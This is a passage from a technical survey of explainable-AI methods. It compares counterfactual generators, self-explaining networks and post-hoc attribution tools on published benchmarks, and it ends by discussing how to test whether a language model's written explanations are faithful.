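In the loan example, the network multiplied an income of 2, a debt of 1 and 3 late payments by 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. Suppose for now that these coefficients stay fixed and all three features have the same MAD. With absolute differences, the closest counterfactual changes only income, because income has the largest coefficient. An income of 2.125 gives 1.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5, which is enough. With squared differences, the closest counterfactual changes all three features, raising income by 0.077 and lowering debt by 0.058 and late payments by 0.019. These changes also give 0.5, but the number of late payments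 must be a whole number, so it can't fall by 0.019.

Wachter and colleagues found similar oddities in a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average predicted grade. With plain squared distances, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction changed the student's race to white, the grade average to 5.3 and the exam score to 28.9. With the MAD distance, it changed the race to white and the exam score to 33.5 but left the grade average at 3.3. The counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance, much as the result of a deletion test depends on the choice of baseline.

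### Running the changed input through the whole network

The search keeps the trained weights w fixed, but a self-explaining network computes its coefficients (here 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2) afresh for every input. Suppose, as before, that the coefficient on income equals 0.5 + 0.3 × debt and the other two are constant. Raising income to 2.125 still works because debt, and therefore the coefficient on income, does not change. The solution that spread the change over three features now fails because its lower debt reduces the coefficient on income to 0.783, giving a logit of 0.46.

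An applicant who both raises income to 2.125 and pays off the debt also gets 2.125 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.46 and is refused again. The advice about income holds only if everything else stays the same.

Removing the debt instead tests how the output depends on the debt. Rerunning the network without it leaves the logit at 0.4. That result doesn't identify the income of 2.125, which gives no information about the debt.

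### Validity, closeness, sparsity and realism

Researchers usually report four measures for a set of counterfactuals:

| Measure | What it records | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of counterfactuals that get the intended output | High |
| Proximity | Average change per feature | Low |
| Sparsity | Number or share of features changed | Low |
| Manifold distance | Distance to the nearest training example | Low |

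The first three are not enough for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual search is nearly the same computation as an adversarial attack, which looks for a tiny change that makes a classifier fail. Adding invisible noise to an X-ray may reverse the diagnosis. The altered image would then be a valid and very close counterfactual, but a doctor would learn nothing about the disease from it. Manifold distance is a rough check on realism, since it grows when a counterfactual resembles nothing in the data.

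Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can also hide a classifier's weaknesses. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which fit the real data, from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned about the data. Some search tools use a second model to keep their results plausible. These tools can find sensible counterfactuals for a classifier that absurd inputs would fool just as easily, and a user who sees only the sensible ones will overrate the classifier.

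### CounterNet trains the generator with the predictor

Wachter's search solves a new problem for every applicant. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, instead train a network that outputs a counterfactual with each prediction. An encoder compresses the input x into a short list of numbers. A predictor turns that list into a probability ŷ(x), and a generator uses the same list, together with the predictor's last hidden layer, to produce the counterfactual x′. Training uses three losses, averaged over the examples:

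- L₁ = (y − ŷ(x))², the prediction error
- L₂ = (ŷ(x) − (1 − ŷ(x′)))², which is small when x and x′ get opposite predictions
- L₃ = (x − x′)², the size of the change

To compute L₂, the system runs x′ through the encoder and predictor, so the generator learns from the whole network's response.

L₁ and L₂ conflict because L₁ rewards confident answers, while L₂ rewards a predictor that changes its answer after a small edit. In the final version of *CounterNet*, published in 2023, each training step therefore makes two updates. The first uses L₁ to improve the encoder and predictor. The second uses L₂ and L₃ to improve the generator while the rest of the network is frozen. An earlier draft let the second update change every weight. The researchers later showed that this makes the predictor more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

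The final version was tested on four tabular datasets, covering income, credit card defaults, home credit and dropout from online courses. The table shows the results averaged over the four datasets. C-CHVAE and VCNet generate counterfactuals for a predictor that has already been trained.

| Method | Validity | Proximity | Share of features changed | Manifold distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.92 | 0.145 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
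| C-CHVAE | 1.00 | 0.226 | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| VCNet | 1.00 | 0.176 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| CounterNet | 1.00 | 0.132 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

CounterNet's counterfactuals altered the input the least on average, and all of them changed the network's prediction. Each took less than a millisecond to generate, compared with more than a second for Wachter's search. CounterNet's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's, but training took about three times as long.

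Training the predictor first and the generator afterwards hardly changed validity but worsened average proximity from 0.132 to 0.194. The benefit of joint training must come from how the generator learns, perhaps because it starts while the predictor is still simple, rather than from the predictor becoming easier to explain, since the second update never changes the predictor. The predictions also don't depend on the counterfactuals, so deleting the generator would leave every prediction unchanged. CounterNet's explanations are trustworthy to the extent that anyone can run the predictor on x′ and check the result, which is equally true of post-hoc counterfactuals and of those that a language model writes in words.

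Changing three-quarters of the features also makes the explanation confusing. In an example Guo and colleagues gave in the earlier draft, the network predicted that a person with a high-school education who worked 48 hours a week would earn less than $50,000. The counterfactual had a doctorate, worked 33.5 hours and was a slightly different age, though the researchers reset the age before writing the advice. The changed input did get the other prediction, but that doesn't show that the shorter hours contributed to it. Restoring the 48 hours and rerunning the network would show whether they did.

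### Attri-Net classifies from the counterfactual change

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, give the counterfactual a part in the decision. For each disease c, a generator takes a chest X-ray x and outputs a map M_c(x) of changes to its pixels, chosen so that x + M_c(x) looks like an X-ray without the disease. An enlarged heart should require large changes and a normal heart almost none. The network averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which turns a 320 by 320 image into a grid of 100 numbers, and a logistic regression computes the diagnosis from that grid alone:

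p(disease c) = σ( Σ wᵢⱼ × averaged mapᵢⱼ )

Here σ converts the sum into a probability. Multiplying the map by the weights w shows where the evidence came from.

Training combines five losses. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second comes from another network that learns to distinguish the altered images from real disease-free ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The third penalises large maps, twice as heavily for images without the disease. The fourth pulls each map towards the average for its class, and those averages then summarise the whole model. The fifth, which is optional, penalises changes outside regions that doctors have marked.

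The researchers compared Attri-Net with an ordinary ResNet-50 on three collections of X-rays, scoring the attribution maps on two measures. For class sensitivity, they arranged the maps of one patient with a disease and three without it in a grid, and measured the share of total attribution on the map of the patient with the disease (0.25 is chance). Disease sensitivity is the share of attribution inside the region that doctors marked. The table shows the range over the three collections. The post-hoc row uses the best of five methods on each collection, all applied to the ResNet.

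| Model | AUC | Class sensitivity | Disease sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with the best post-hoc method | 0.764–0.875 | 0.317–0.688 | 0.067–0.278 |
| Attri-Net without marked regions | 0.779–0.873 | 0.684–0.951 | 0.075–0.207 |
| Attri-Net with approximate marked regions | 0.773–0.848 | 0.622–0.965 | 0.156–0.400 |

Attri-Net diagnosed about as well as the ResNet. Its maps separated sick patients from healthy ones much better, partly because its training penalises large maps for healthy patients. Without marked regions, it located disease no better than SHAP on two of the three collections. An earlier paper on the same design, *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), suggests that changes outside the marked regions may reflect other effects that tend to accompany a disease.

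Neither measure tests faithfulness. The logistic regression does use the map, but the generator that produces the map is a deep network that sees the whole image. Accuracy also constrains the maps only loosely. On one collection, training with all five losses instead of the classification loss alone raised AUC from 0.756 to 0.774, while class sensitivity rose from 0.436 to 0.965.

Sun and colleagues printed the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the training images with enlarged hearts. The average map for enlarged hearts showed the text clearly, so a developer could have spotted the shortcut. About 75% of the text's pixels ranked in the top tenth of the map by value. This fell to 0.2% after training with a loss that discouraged changes outside the centre of the image. But the generator could still detect the text and alter the heart in response, much as a selector can encode a label in its choice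 of pixels. The reported scores describe only the maps, so they can't rule this out. Erasing the text from an X-ray and rerunning the network would show whether the text still affects the prediction.

The altered image also needs to be run through Attri-Net again before it counts as a counterfactual for the classifier. Training makes x + M_c(x) resemble a healthy image, as judged by the network that scores realism, but none of the five losses requires Attri-Net to diagnose that image as healthy.

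### Counterfactuals made of named concepts

Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, change named concepts because a radiologist can't easily interpret changes to thousands of pixels. In their illustration, a knee X-ray shows a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, and the model grades the arthritis as 2. Switching off "bone spurs" leaves the grade at 2. To produce a counterfactual with grade 1, the model switches off "narrowed joint space" and leaves "bone spurs" on.

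Like other concept bottlenecks, the model turns the image into a hidden list of numbers z, predicts yes-or-no concepts c from z, and predicts the class y from c. To produce a counterfactual, it combines z, c, y and the requested class y′ into a second hidden list z′. The same concept predictor turns z′ into new concepts c′, and the same label predictor is applied to c′ to test whether the result is y′. The model draws z and z′ at random around predicted averages, so it can produce several counterfactuals for one image. Training rewards correct concepts, correct classes, and counterfactuals that reach the requested class. Further terms in the training objective keep the distributions of z and z′ regular and close to each other, which discourages unnecessary changes.

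Dominici and colleagues compared this design with post-hoc generators that search the concepts of a standard bottleneck model. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that reached the requested class.

| Method | Simple shapes (7 concepts) | Sums of two digits (20 concepts) | Birds (118 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayCon | 100.0 | 94.6 | 66.2 |
| C-CHVAE | 98.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 |
| VAE-CF | 100.0 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
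| VCNet | 100.0 | 89.9 | 93.1 |
| Built-in counterfactuals | 100.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The network with the built-in generator classified about as well as the standard model. The generator took a few seconds on the bird dataset, as did VAE-CF and VCNet, while BayCon and C-CHVAE took up to a few hours. Its validity was less than four points higher than that of the best post-hoc method on each dataset. A team that already has a concept model may not find that gain worth retraining for.

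Switching off the concept "narrowed joint space" shows how the label predictor responds to a different list of concepts, but not how the full model would respond to an X-ray of a healthier knee. The same limit applies to corrections to any concept bottleneck.

### When training changes the model it explains

Joint training had a larger effect on what the model relied on. Dominici and colleagues altered the shapes data so that colour correlated with the class, although shape should determine it. In the standard bottleneck model, changing the colour concepts had an average effect of 0.17 on the prediction, as large as the effect of any shape. In the jointly trained model, the effect of colour was 0.02, and the effects of the three shapes ranged from 0.18 to 0.32. The researchers attribute this to the training, arguing that learning to change as few concepts as possible forces the label predictor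 to depend on a few decisive ones.

This is a good result if colour is a shortcut, but the same pressure could make a medical model ignore a weak but real symptom, because counterfactuals are simpler without it. The simpler explanations also describe the new model, so they don't show why the old one relied on colour.

Altmeyer and colleagues change the model on purpose. Their method keeps the ordinary architecture and has no generator. During training, it searches for counterfactuals x′, pairs each with a real example x⁺ of the target class, and adds this term to the loss:

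logit(x′) − logit(x⁺)

Both logits are for the target class. Minimising the term makes the model less confident about its own counterfactuals and more confident about real examples, until the two become hard to tell apart. The method also saves early steps of each search, where no feature has changed much, and trains the model to keep its original answer on them. Another penalty stops the logits from growing without limit.

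Users can protect a feature such as age, which a loan applicant can't change at will. The method then copies the counterfactual's age into the real example, so training doesn't penalize a difference in age, and realism has to come from the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and under certain assumptions about the data, this makes the model less sensitive to age relative to the other features.

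Across nine datasets, counterfactuals moved 16% closer to real examples of the target class on average. When some features were protected, the changes needed to flip a prediction shrank by 18% on average. They shrank by 66% on one credit dataset, but grew by 18% on another and by 35% on handwritten digits. The network's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the first credit dataset and fell from 0.20 to zero on the second. Smaller counterfactual changes are therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a protected feature.

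### When ablation and counterfactuals disagree

Mothilal and colleagues applied several explanation methods to a model that predicts hospital admissions from more than 200 features. A ranking based on counterfactuals put triage information first, LIME put patients' main complaints first, and SHAP put demographic features first. An analyst using only one of these methods would have reached an account of the model that depended on which one they used.

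Limiting the search to chosen features makes such conflicts easier to resolve. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual changes income, but removing the late payments also leads to approval, with a logit of 1.0. If only late payments may change, the search finds that reducing them from three to two is enough for approval, with a logit of 0.6. If only debt may change, the search finds no counterfactual, because the two effects of debt cancel.

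A counterfactual sometimes changes a feature even though deleting that feature has no effect. The feature may have a substitute, as "awful" does in a review that also contains "boring". Its value may already equal the baseline, so deleting it changes nothing. Or the counterfactual may have changed it only to keep the example realistic, without affecting the output. Undoing the counterfactual's changes one at a time, and then in combinations, separates the changes required for the new output from the incidental ones. If undoing a barely visible change flips the output back, the counterfactual may be adversarial, and a tester should look for real examples with the same property.

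In the opposite case, deleting a feature has a large effect but the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. This usually means that a smaller change to other features was enough or that the search was not allowed to change this one, so it is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant. For example, in Wachter and colleagues' network for law students, the counterfactuals for reaching an average prediction changed black students' race to white and raised their low scores, but for a white student with a low score they only raised the score. An auditor who read only the white student's counterfactual would have found no sign that the network used race.

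## Comparing built-in explanations with post-hoc tools

A lender with a self-explaining network can show applicants the contributions the network computed, or ignore them and run SHAP on the same network. Both explanations describe the same decisions, so a test can show which describes them better. More often, researchers compare a self-explaining network's own explanations with SHAP's explanations of an ordinary network. If SHAP's explanations do worse, the cause may be SHAP, or the ordinary network may be harder to explain. This second comparison is useful to a lender still choosing a network, while a lender that already has a self-explaining one needs the first.

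### What a fair comparison needs

The built-in and post-hoc explanations should cover the same inputs, divided into the same units, because ranking 4 patches of an image is easier than ranking 64. If the test compares two networks, both need training on inputs with parts missing. Otherwise, a larger drop in one network's output may only mean that it handles missing parts worse.

The score should not depend on how confident a network is. If removing the highlighted words lowers a logit from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50, so comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is 0.23. Multiplying all the network's logits by four changes none of its answers, but the probability now falls from 0.98 to 0.50, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.48. The rank correlation between the attributions and the drops in the logit stays the same.

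Researchers should also report accuracy next to the score, because a network that bases every answer on the same pixel is easy to explain but inaccurate.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a faithfulness measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Even careful measures can rank the same explanations differently if they differ in these choices.

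### Blanking one patch at a time on ImageNet

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test that can compare different networks on ordinary photographs. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches. The tester replaces one patch at a time with zeros and records how far the logit for the correct class drops. The score compares these drops with the explanation:

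IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r(Aₙ, Dₙ)

For photograph n, Aₙ lists the total attribution inside each of the 16 patches and Dₙ lists the 16 drops. The score is Spearman's rank correlation r between the two lists, averaged over all N photographs.

Before the test, the researchers trained every network for another 30 passes through the data, with one random patch blanked in half of the photographs. The test uses only intact photographs and photographs with one blank patch, and the networks saw both kinds during this training. Because the position of the blank is random, it can't reveal the class. Unlike ROAR, the test needs only one retrained network for all attribution methods.

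The extra training appears to have worked. When the researchers blanked the patch whose removal hurt most, ResNet-50's accuracy was 41.9% before the training and 54.0% after. The training also changed the network little. Its probabilities for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another standard network, VGG-16.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods, including variants and the built-in maps of two self-explaining networks, BagNet-33 and a B-cos version of ResNet-50. The table gives some of the results.

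| Network | Explanation | IDSDS | Accuracy after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Input × gradient | 0.070 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | RISE (many randomly masked copies) | 0.131 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 76.92% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in map | 0.314 | 75.81% |
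| BagNet-33 | Built-in map | 0.797 | 68.37% |

BagNet's score is about three times the best post-hoc score, while B-cos has a much smaller lead. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the researchers replaced patches with random values (a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking) or blurred them (0.96). Using 4 or 64 patches also gave similar rankings, although with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

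Using a different kind of test changed the ranking much more. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM outscored integrated gradients with a random baseline both in an incremental deletion test (0.537 to 0.198) and when single patches were blanked (0.342 to 0.261). Grad-CAM lost its lead only after the networks had learned to handle blanks.

### Why this test suits BagNet

Removing one patch at a time works best when a network adds up separate contributions. Suppose three patches have the values a = b = c = 1, and a network outputs max(a, b) + 0.3c. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the maximum at 1, while removing c lowers the output by 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.3 for c. Patch c therefore ranks first by drop in output but last by Shapley value, and the rank correlation between the two measures is −1.

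Another network outputs a + b + 0.3c. Its drops and Shapley values are both 1, 1 and 0.3, so the rank correlation is 1. Exactly computed Shapley values can therefore get either the worst or the best possible score, depending on the network.

BagNet is close to the additive network because it averages evidence from windows only 33 pixels wide. In a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a 4 by 4 grid has patches 56 pixels wide, so many windows fit inside one patch. Others cross a border between patches, which may be one reason the score is 0.797 rather than 1. ResNet-50 can combine distant parts of a photograph, and a list of 16 separate scores cannot fully express those combinations.

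Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified model that processes each patch independently, which the real network may not do. They consider this reasonable because every explanation simplifies and other deletion tests make similar assumptions. That defence is good when the test ranks tools on one network, but weaker when it compares two networks, because one may fit the assumption better than the other.

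BagNet's map is a good guide to which single patch matters, so it helps predict what the network would do without that patch. Part of the gap between 0.797 and 0.255 may come from interactions between patches, and this test doesn't measure whether an explanation captures those. The gap therefore doesn't mean that integrated gradients describes ResNet-50 badly.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

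Researchers do not need to blank out part of an image if they can redraw the image without it. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They removed a random number of parts from each bird in half of the training images, so the networks were also trained on birds without a beak or tail.

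They tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method on three qualities. Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are sufficient and necessary for the prediction, with a penalty for highlighting parts that don't matter. Correctness is the rank correlation between each part's score and the drop in the logit when that part is missing, rescaled so 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity is high if the explanations for two species each highlight the parts that belong to that species.

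| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 100% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 99% |
| B-cos, built-in | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 96% |
| ResNet-50 with integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vision transformer with RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 98% |
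| ProtoPNet, built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 94% |

BagNet had the best mean score, but RISE, a post-hoc tool, had the best correctness score. B-cos and an ordinary ResNet-50 with integrated gradients effectively tied, because their mean scores differed by 0.01 and retraining could change a mean score by up to 0.039. BagNet did not repeat its large lead on ImageNet, even though both studies measured how removing single parts of an image affected networks trained on such removals.

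ProtoPNet scored far below the leading post-hoc tools. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts it rated highest tended to matter least. The scoring method may explain some of this gap, because the researchers had to convert ProtoPNet's matched rectangles into scores for body parts. But when they examined 1,000 matched patches directly, only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the prototype, and 26.3% didn't touch any part of the bird.

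A mean score can also mislead. LIME's was about 0.30 on every network, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, because the researchers entered zero for correctness and contrastivity. They could not compute either one because the version of LIME they used only marks areas as important or not.

### B-cos language models

Wang and colleagues compared explanations within one model and between two models. They trained an ordinary version and a B-cos version of BERT, a 2018 language model, on news topics, film reviews and hate speech, then ran post-hoc tools on both versions. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, showing only the best post-hoc tool in each case.

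| Data | Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The B-cos model's built-in explanations beat the best post-hoc tool on ordinary BERT by 14.6 points on average, and the best post-hoc tool on the same B-cos model by 8.7 points. On film reviews, the lead shrank by more than two-thirds when LIME was applied to the B-cos model. On hate speech, the best post-hoc score was the same on both models, so the lead did not change.

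Testing other tools on the B-cos model may also put them at a disadvantage. A sampling method for Shapley values scored 44.0 on ordinary BERT for news topics but 15.9 on the B-cos version. Comprehensiveness also depends on the model's confidence, and the B-cos models were trained with a different loss that raises the logit of the correct class. This can distort comparisons between models but not within one.

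Wang and colleagues also ran a test that uses neither masking nor confidence scores. They joined pieces of text from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the text from that class. B-cos explanations scored higher than the best post-hoc tool on ordinary BERT for news topics (87.9% against 84.5%) and hate speech (77.6% against 67.2%). On film reviews, Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored slightly higher than B-cos (71.3% against 70.3%).

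Five annotators also rated the B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those of three post-hoc tools. These ratings measure plausibility. B-cos explained 100 reviews in 0.08 seconds, while the fastest post-hoc tool tested for speed took 0.76 seconds.

### A vision transformer that learned from SHAP

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) gave existing image classifiers the ability to explain their own predictions. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, here 49, and computes one list of numbers for each patch and another for the whole image. Its last layer turns the whole-image list into class logits. The researchers apply the same layer to each patch's list and use the results as attributions.

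They trained this network on ImageNet twice, once only to classify and once to classify and also reproduce attributions from Kernel SHAP. Subtracting the first set of weights from the second gives what they call an explainability vector:

τ = θ(classify and explain) − θ(classify)

They then added 0.7τ to the weights of classifiers trained for other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Those classifiers produced attributions without being trained on SHAP maps for their own data.

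To test the attributions, the researchers masked patches in order of importance and applied four measures on each of ten datasets. The built-in attributions matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36 of the 40 comparisons and beat random attributions in all 40. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP on the same altered network, so differences in confidence between networks can't explain the result. The altered network's accuracy averaged 91.1%, compared with 91.4% before the change.

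A network trained to imitate Kernel SHAP can do better than Kernel SHAP, probably because Kernel SHAP's estimates are noisy. Kernel SHAP used 500 random samples per image, and two such runs on the same network often disagreed about the ten most important patches. Their average overlap, measured as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.211, while random lists would give about 0.12. The learned attributions reached 0.279 against the same reference, probably because training averaged out some of the noise. The network therefore improved on an estimate of SHAP's scores, which is weaker evidence against SHAP than improving on the exact scores would be.

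Some of what the network learned was not specific to the image. The researchers also made a vector from SHAP maps shuffled between images, so that each map was paired with the wrong image. This vector still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank agreement with Kernel SHAP and 57% of the improvement in finding the top patch. The network may have learned, for instance, that central patches usually matter more. A fixed map of average importance would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than random attributions.

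The class logits also don't pass through the patch scores, so discarding the attributions wouldn't change any predictions. However, Yoshikawa and colleagues found that the two outputs share most of their computation until the final layers. They recommend post-hoc tools such as Kernel SHAP when no one is allowed to modify the deployed model.

### A concept model against LIME and Grad-CAM

*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that built-in explanations clearly outperform post-hoc ones, but its comparison is not like for like. The network has two branches, one that predicts the class in the usual way and one that computes concepts and predicts the class from them. Training encourages the two predictions to agree.

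The paper defines faithfulness as how often the explanation alone leads to the correct label. For its own model, this is the accuracy of the concept branch, which was 59.7% on ImageNet. For LIME and Grad-CAM, it is the network's accuracy on images altered according to the explanation, which was 29.4% for LIME and 47.5% for Grad-CAM. The concept branch was trained for exactly this task, while the altered images may have been unlike anything in the network's training data.

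Accuracy is also the wrong measure, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should lead to that same wrong answer, and accuracy counts this as a failure. Sarkar and colleagues separately measured how often the answer from the concepts matched the network's own, and on ImageNet it did for 90.2% of images. A fairer test would measure how often each explanation reproduces the network's own answer, after training the network on images altered in the same way.

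### Results side by side

The earlier results for Attri-Net on X-rays and CounterNet on tabular data were also mixed. The next table summarizes the main comparisons. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Models | Built-in | Best post-hoc | Accuracy, self-explaining / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues, ImageNet: BagNet, IDSDS | Two | 0.797 | 0.255 | 68.4% / 76.9% |
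| Hesse and colleagues, ImageNet: B-cos, IDSDS | Two | 0.314 | 0.255 | 75.8% / 76.9% |
| Hesse and colleagues, artificial birds: BagNet, correctness | Two | 0.76 | 0.79 | 100% / 98% |
| Hesse and colleagues, artificial birds: ProtoPNet, correctness | Two | 0.24 | 0.79 | 94% / 98% |
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews: comprehensiveness | Two | 75.3 | 58.3 | 89.9% / 94.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, film reviews: comprehensiveness | One | 75.3 | 70.1 | 89.9% (same model) |
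| Wang and colleagues, film reviews: joined texts | Two | 70.3 | 71.3 | 89.9% / 94.1% |
| Yoshikawa and colleagues: masking patches | One | As good or better in 36 of 40 | Better in 4 of 40 | 91.1% / 91.4% |
| Bassan and colleagues, ImageNet: explanations that withstood an attack | Two | 80.9%, using 0.46% of pixels | 90.9%, using 79% of pixels | 4.7% lower |
| Attri-Net, X-rays: locating disease without markings | Two | 0.075–0.207 | 0.067–0.278 | AUC 0.779–0.873 / 0.764–0.875 |

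Built-in explanations outperform post-hoc tools more often than not, but the margin depends heavily on the design and the test. The two comparisons made within a single model are the most informative about the explanation method. In both, the built-in explanation usually did better, but by less than the largest gaps between models would suggest.

### Whether the explanation or the model makes the difference

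An apparent advantage of built-in explanations can come entirely from the model, as in a neural additive model. If SHAP fills in missing features independently, the Shapley value of feature i is its term fᵢ(xᵢ) minus that term's average. The average is zero in these models, so exact SHAP scores equal the built-in contributions. In the earlier additive loan model, both methods would give an income of 2 a score of 1.6.

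Ji and colleagues suggest using such models to test post-hoc tools, because the right answers are known. If a tool explains an additive model incorrectly, the error shows a flaw in the tool. They also recommend using post-hoc tools to look for weaknesses in self-explaining networks, many of which contain approximations and opaque parts.

BagNet is a similar case. Both BagNet and ResNet-50 end by averaging features over all positions in the image and applying a linear classifier. Grad-CAM weights features by their gradients, which in such a network equal the classifier's weights up to a constant. Grad-CAM on BagNet would therefore reproduce the built-in map, except that it sets negative evidence to zero. Yet the built-in map scored 0.797 on BagNet, while Grad-CAM scored 0.236 on ResNet-50.

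The missing negative evidence and ResNet-50's coarser grid may account for some of that gap, but the largest difference is that each position in ResNet-50's last layer can depend on most of the photograph, not just a small window. Running Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on BagNet would show how much of the gap remains.

Hesse and colleagues also found that scores varied with the network even when the explanation methods stayed the same. Most post-hoc tools scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as networks got deeper or wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers, raised scores, and removing the constants that layers add raised them further for almost all methods.

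For a team that has yet to choose a model, it hardly matters which part deserves the credit, because the team gets both.

### The cost in accuracy

BagNet led on ImageNet, but its accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's. The gap was 11.9 points before the extra training, which raised BagNet's accuracy from 64.2% to 68.4% and so changed BagNet more than the other networks. On the artificial birds, BagNet was as accurate as ResNet-50. How much accuracy a network loses when it is restricted to small patches evidently depends on how much of the image the task needs.

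B-cos networks lose less accuracy. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 1.1 points behind the ordinary one on ImageNet after the extra training, and about 4 points behind on the artificial birds. For text, the loss was around 1 point on news topics and hate speech, but 4.2 points on film reviews. Wang and colleagues reduced the film-review loss to 2.3 points by first training the converted model on unlabelled text for 20 passes. This also raised its score on the joined texts from about 70% to 76.7%, above the best post-hoc result, but took about five times as many training steps as ordinary BERT.

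Conversion can have drawbacks that average accuracy doesn't show. In the hate-speech data, annotators had labelled 49% of the texts containing the word "black" as hateful. Ordinary BERT flagged 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 flagged 57%, and one with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. The conversion increased this over-flagging, although the explanations may help a developer notice it.

For large language models, the evidence is less direct because Steerling-8B and the models Madsen and colleagues compared it with also differ in data and training.

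Hesse and colleagues also plotted each network's best IDSDS against its ImageNet accuracy and found that the score tended to fall as accuracy rose. This complicates the usual comparison between BagNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-18, a smaller ordinary network, reached 70.6% accuracy after the extra training, which is still higher than BagNet's, and post-hoc tools tend to describe it more accurately than they describe ResNet-50. A team that can accept BagNet's accuracy should therefore compare BagNet's maps with the best post-hoc explanations of a network like ResNet-18, which also gives up some accuracy for better explanations.

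## When a language model explains its answer in words

A chatbot that calls a film review negative can also explain why, perhaps by writing that the word "awful" decided its answer. It produces this explanation like all its text, by predicting one token after another. In a neural additive model or Steerling-8B, the contributions in the explanation are part of the sum that gives the logit, but a chatbot's answer is not calculated from its explanation in this way. Ordinary training rewards text that resembles the training data and, later, text that people rate highly. Neither reward depends on whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer.

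Many models write their reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, though something else in the prompt may influence it more. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it but may still accurately describe what did. Most tests of written explanations measure that accuracy.

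### Tests that need only the model's outputs

A tester can ask the model which words mattered, mask them and rerun the model. If the answer and its probability hardly change, the explanation looks wrong. This is the deletion test, and it still fails when another word left in the text, such as "boring", can support the same answer.

The tester can also ask the model for a small edit that would change its answer, then submit the edited text in a new conversation to see whether the counterfactual is valid. The tester needs to check that the edit is small, since rewriting the whole review as praise would change almost any classifier's answer.

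Siegel and colleagues test explanations by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and rerunning the model. If the new word changes the answer, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-72B read about a teacher warning her students to be quiet in a museum. Asked how this relates to the statement that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip, it chose "neutral". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model chose "contradiction" and mentioned "exultantly" in its explanation.

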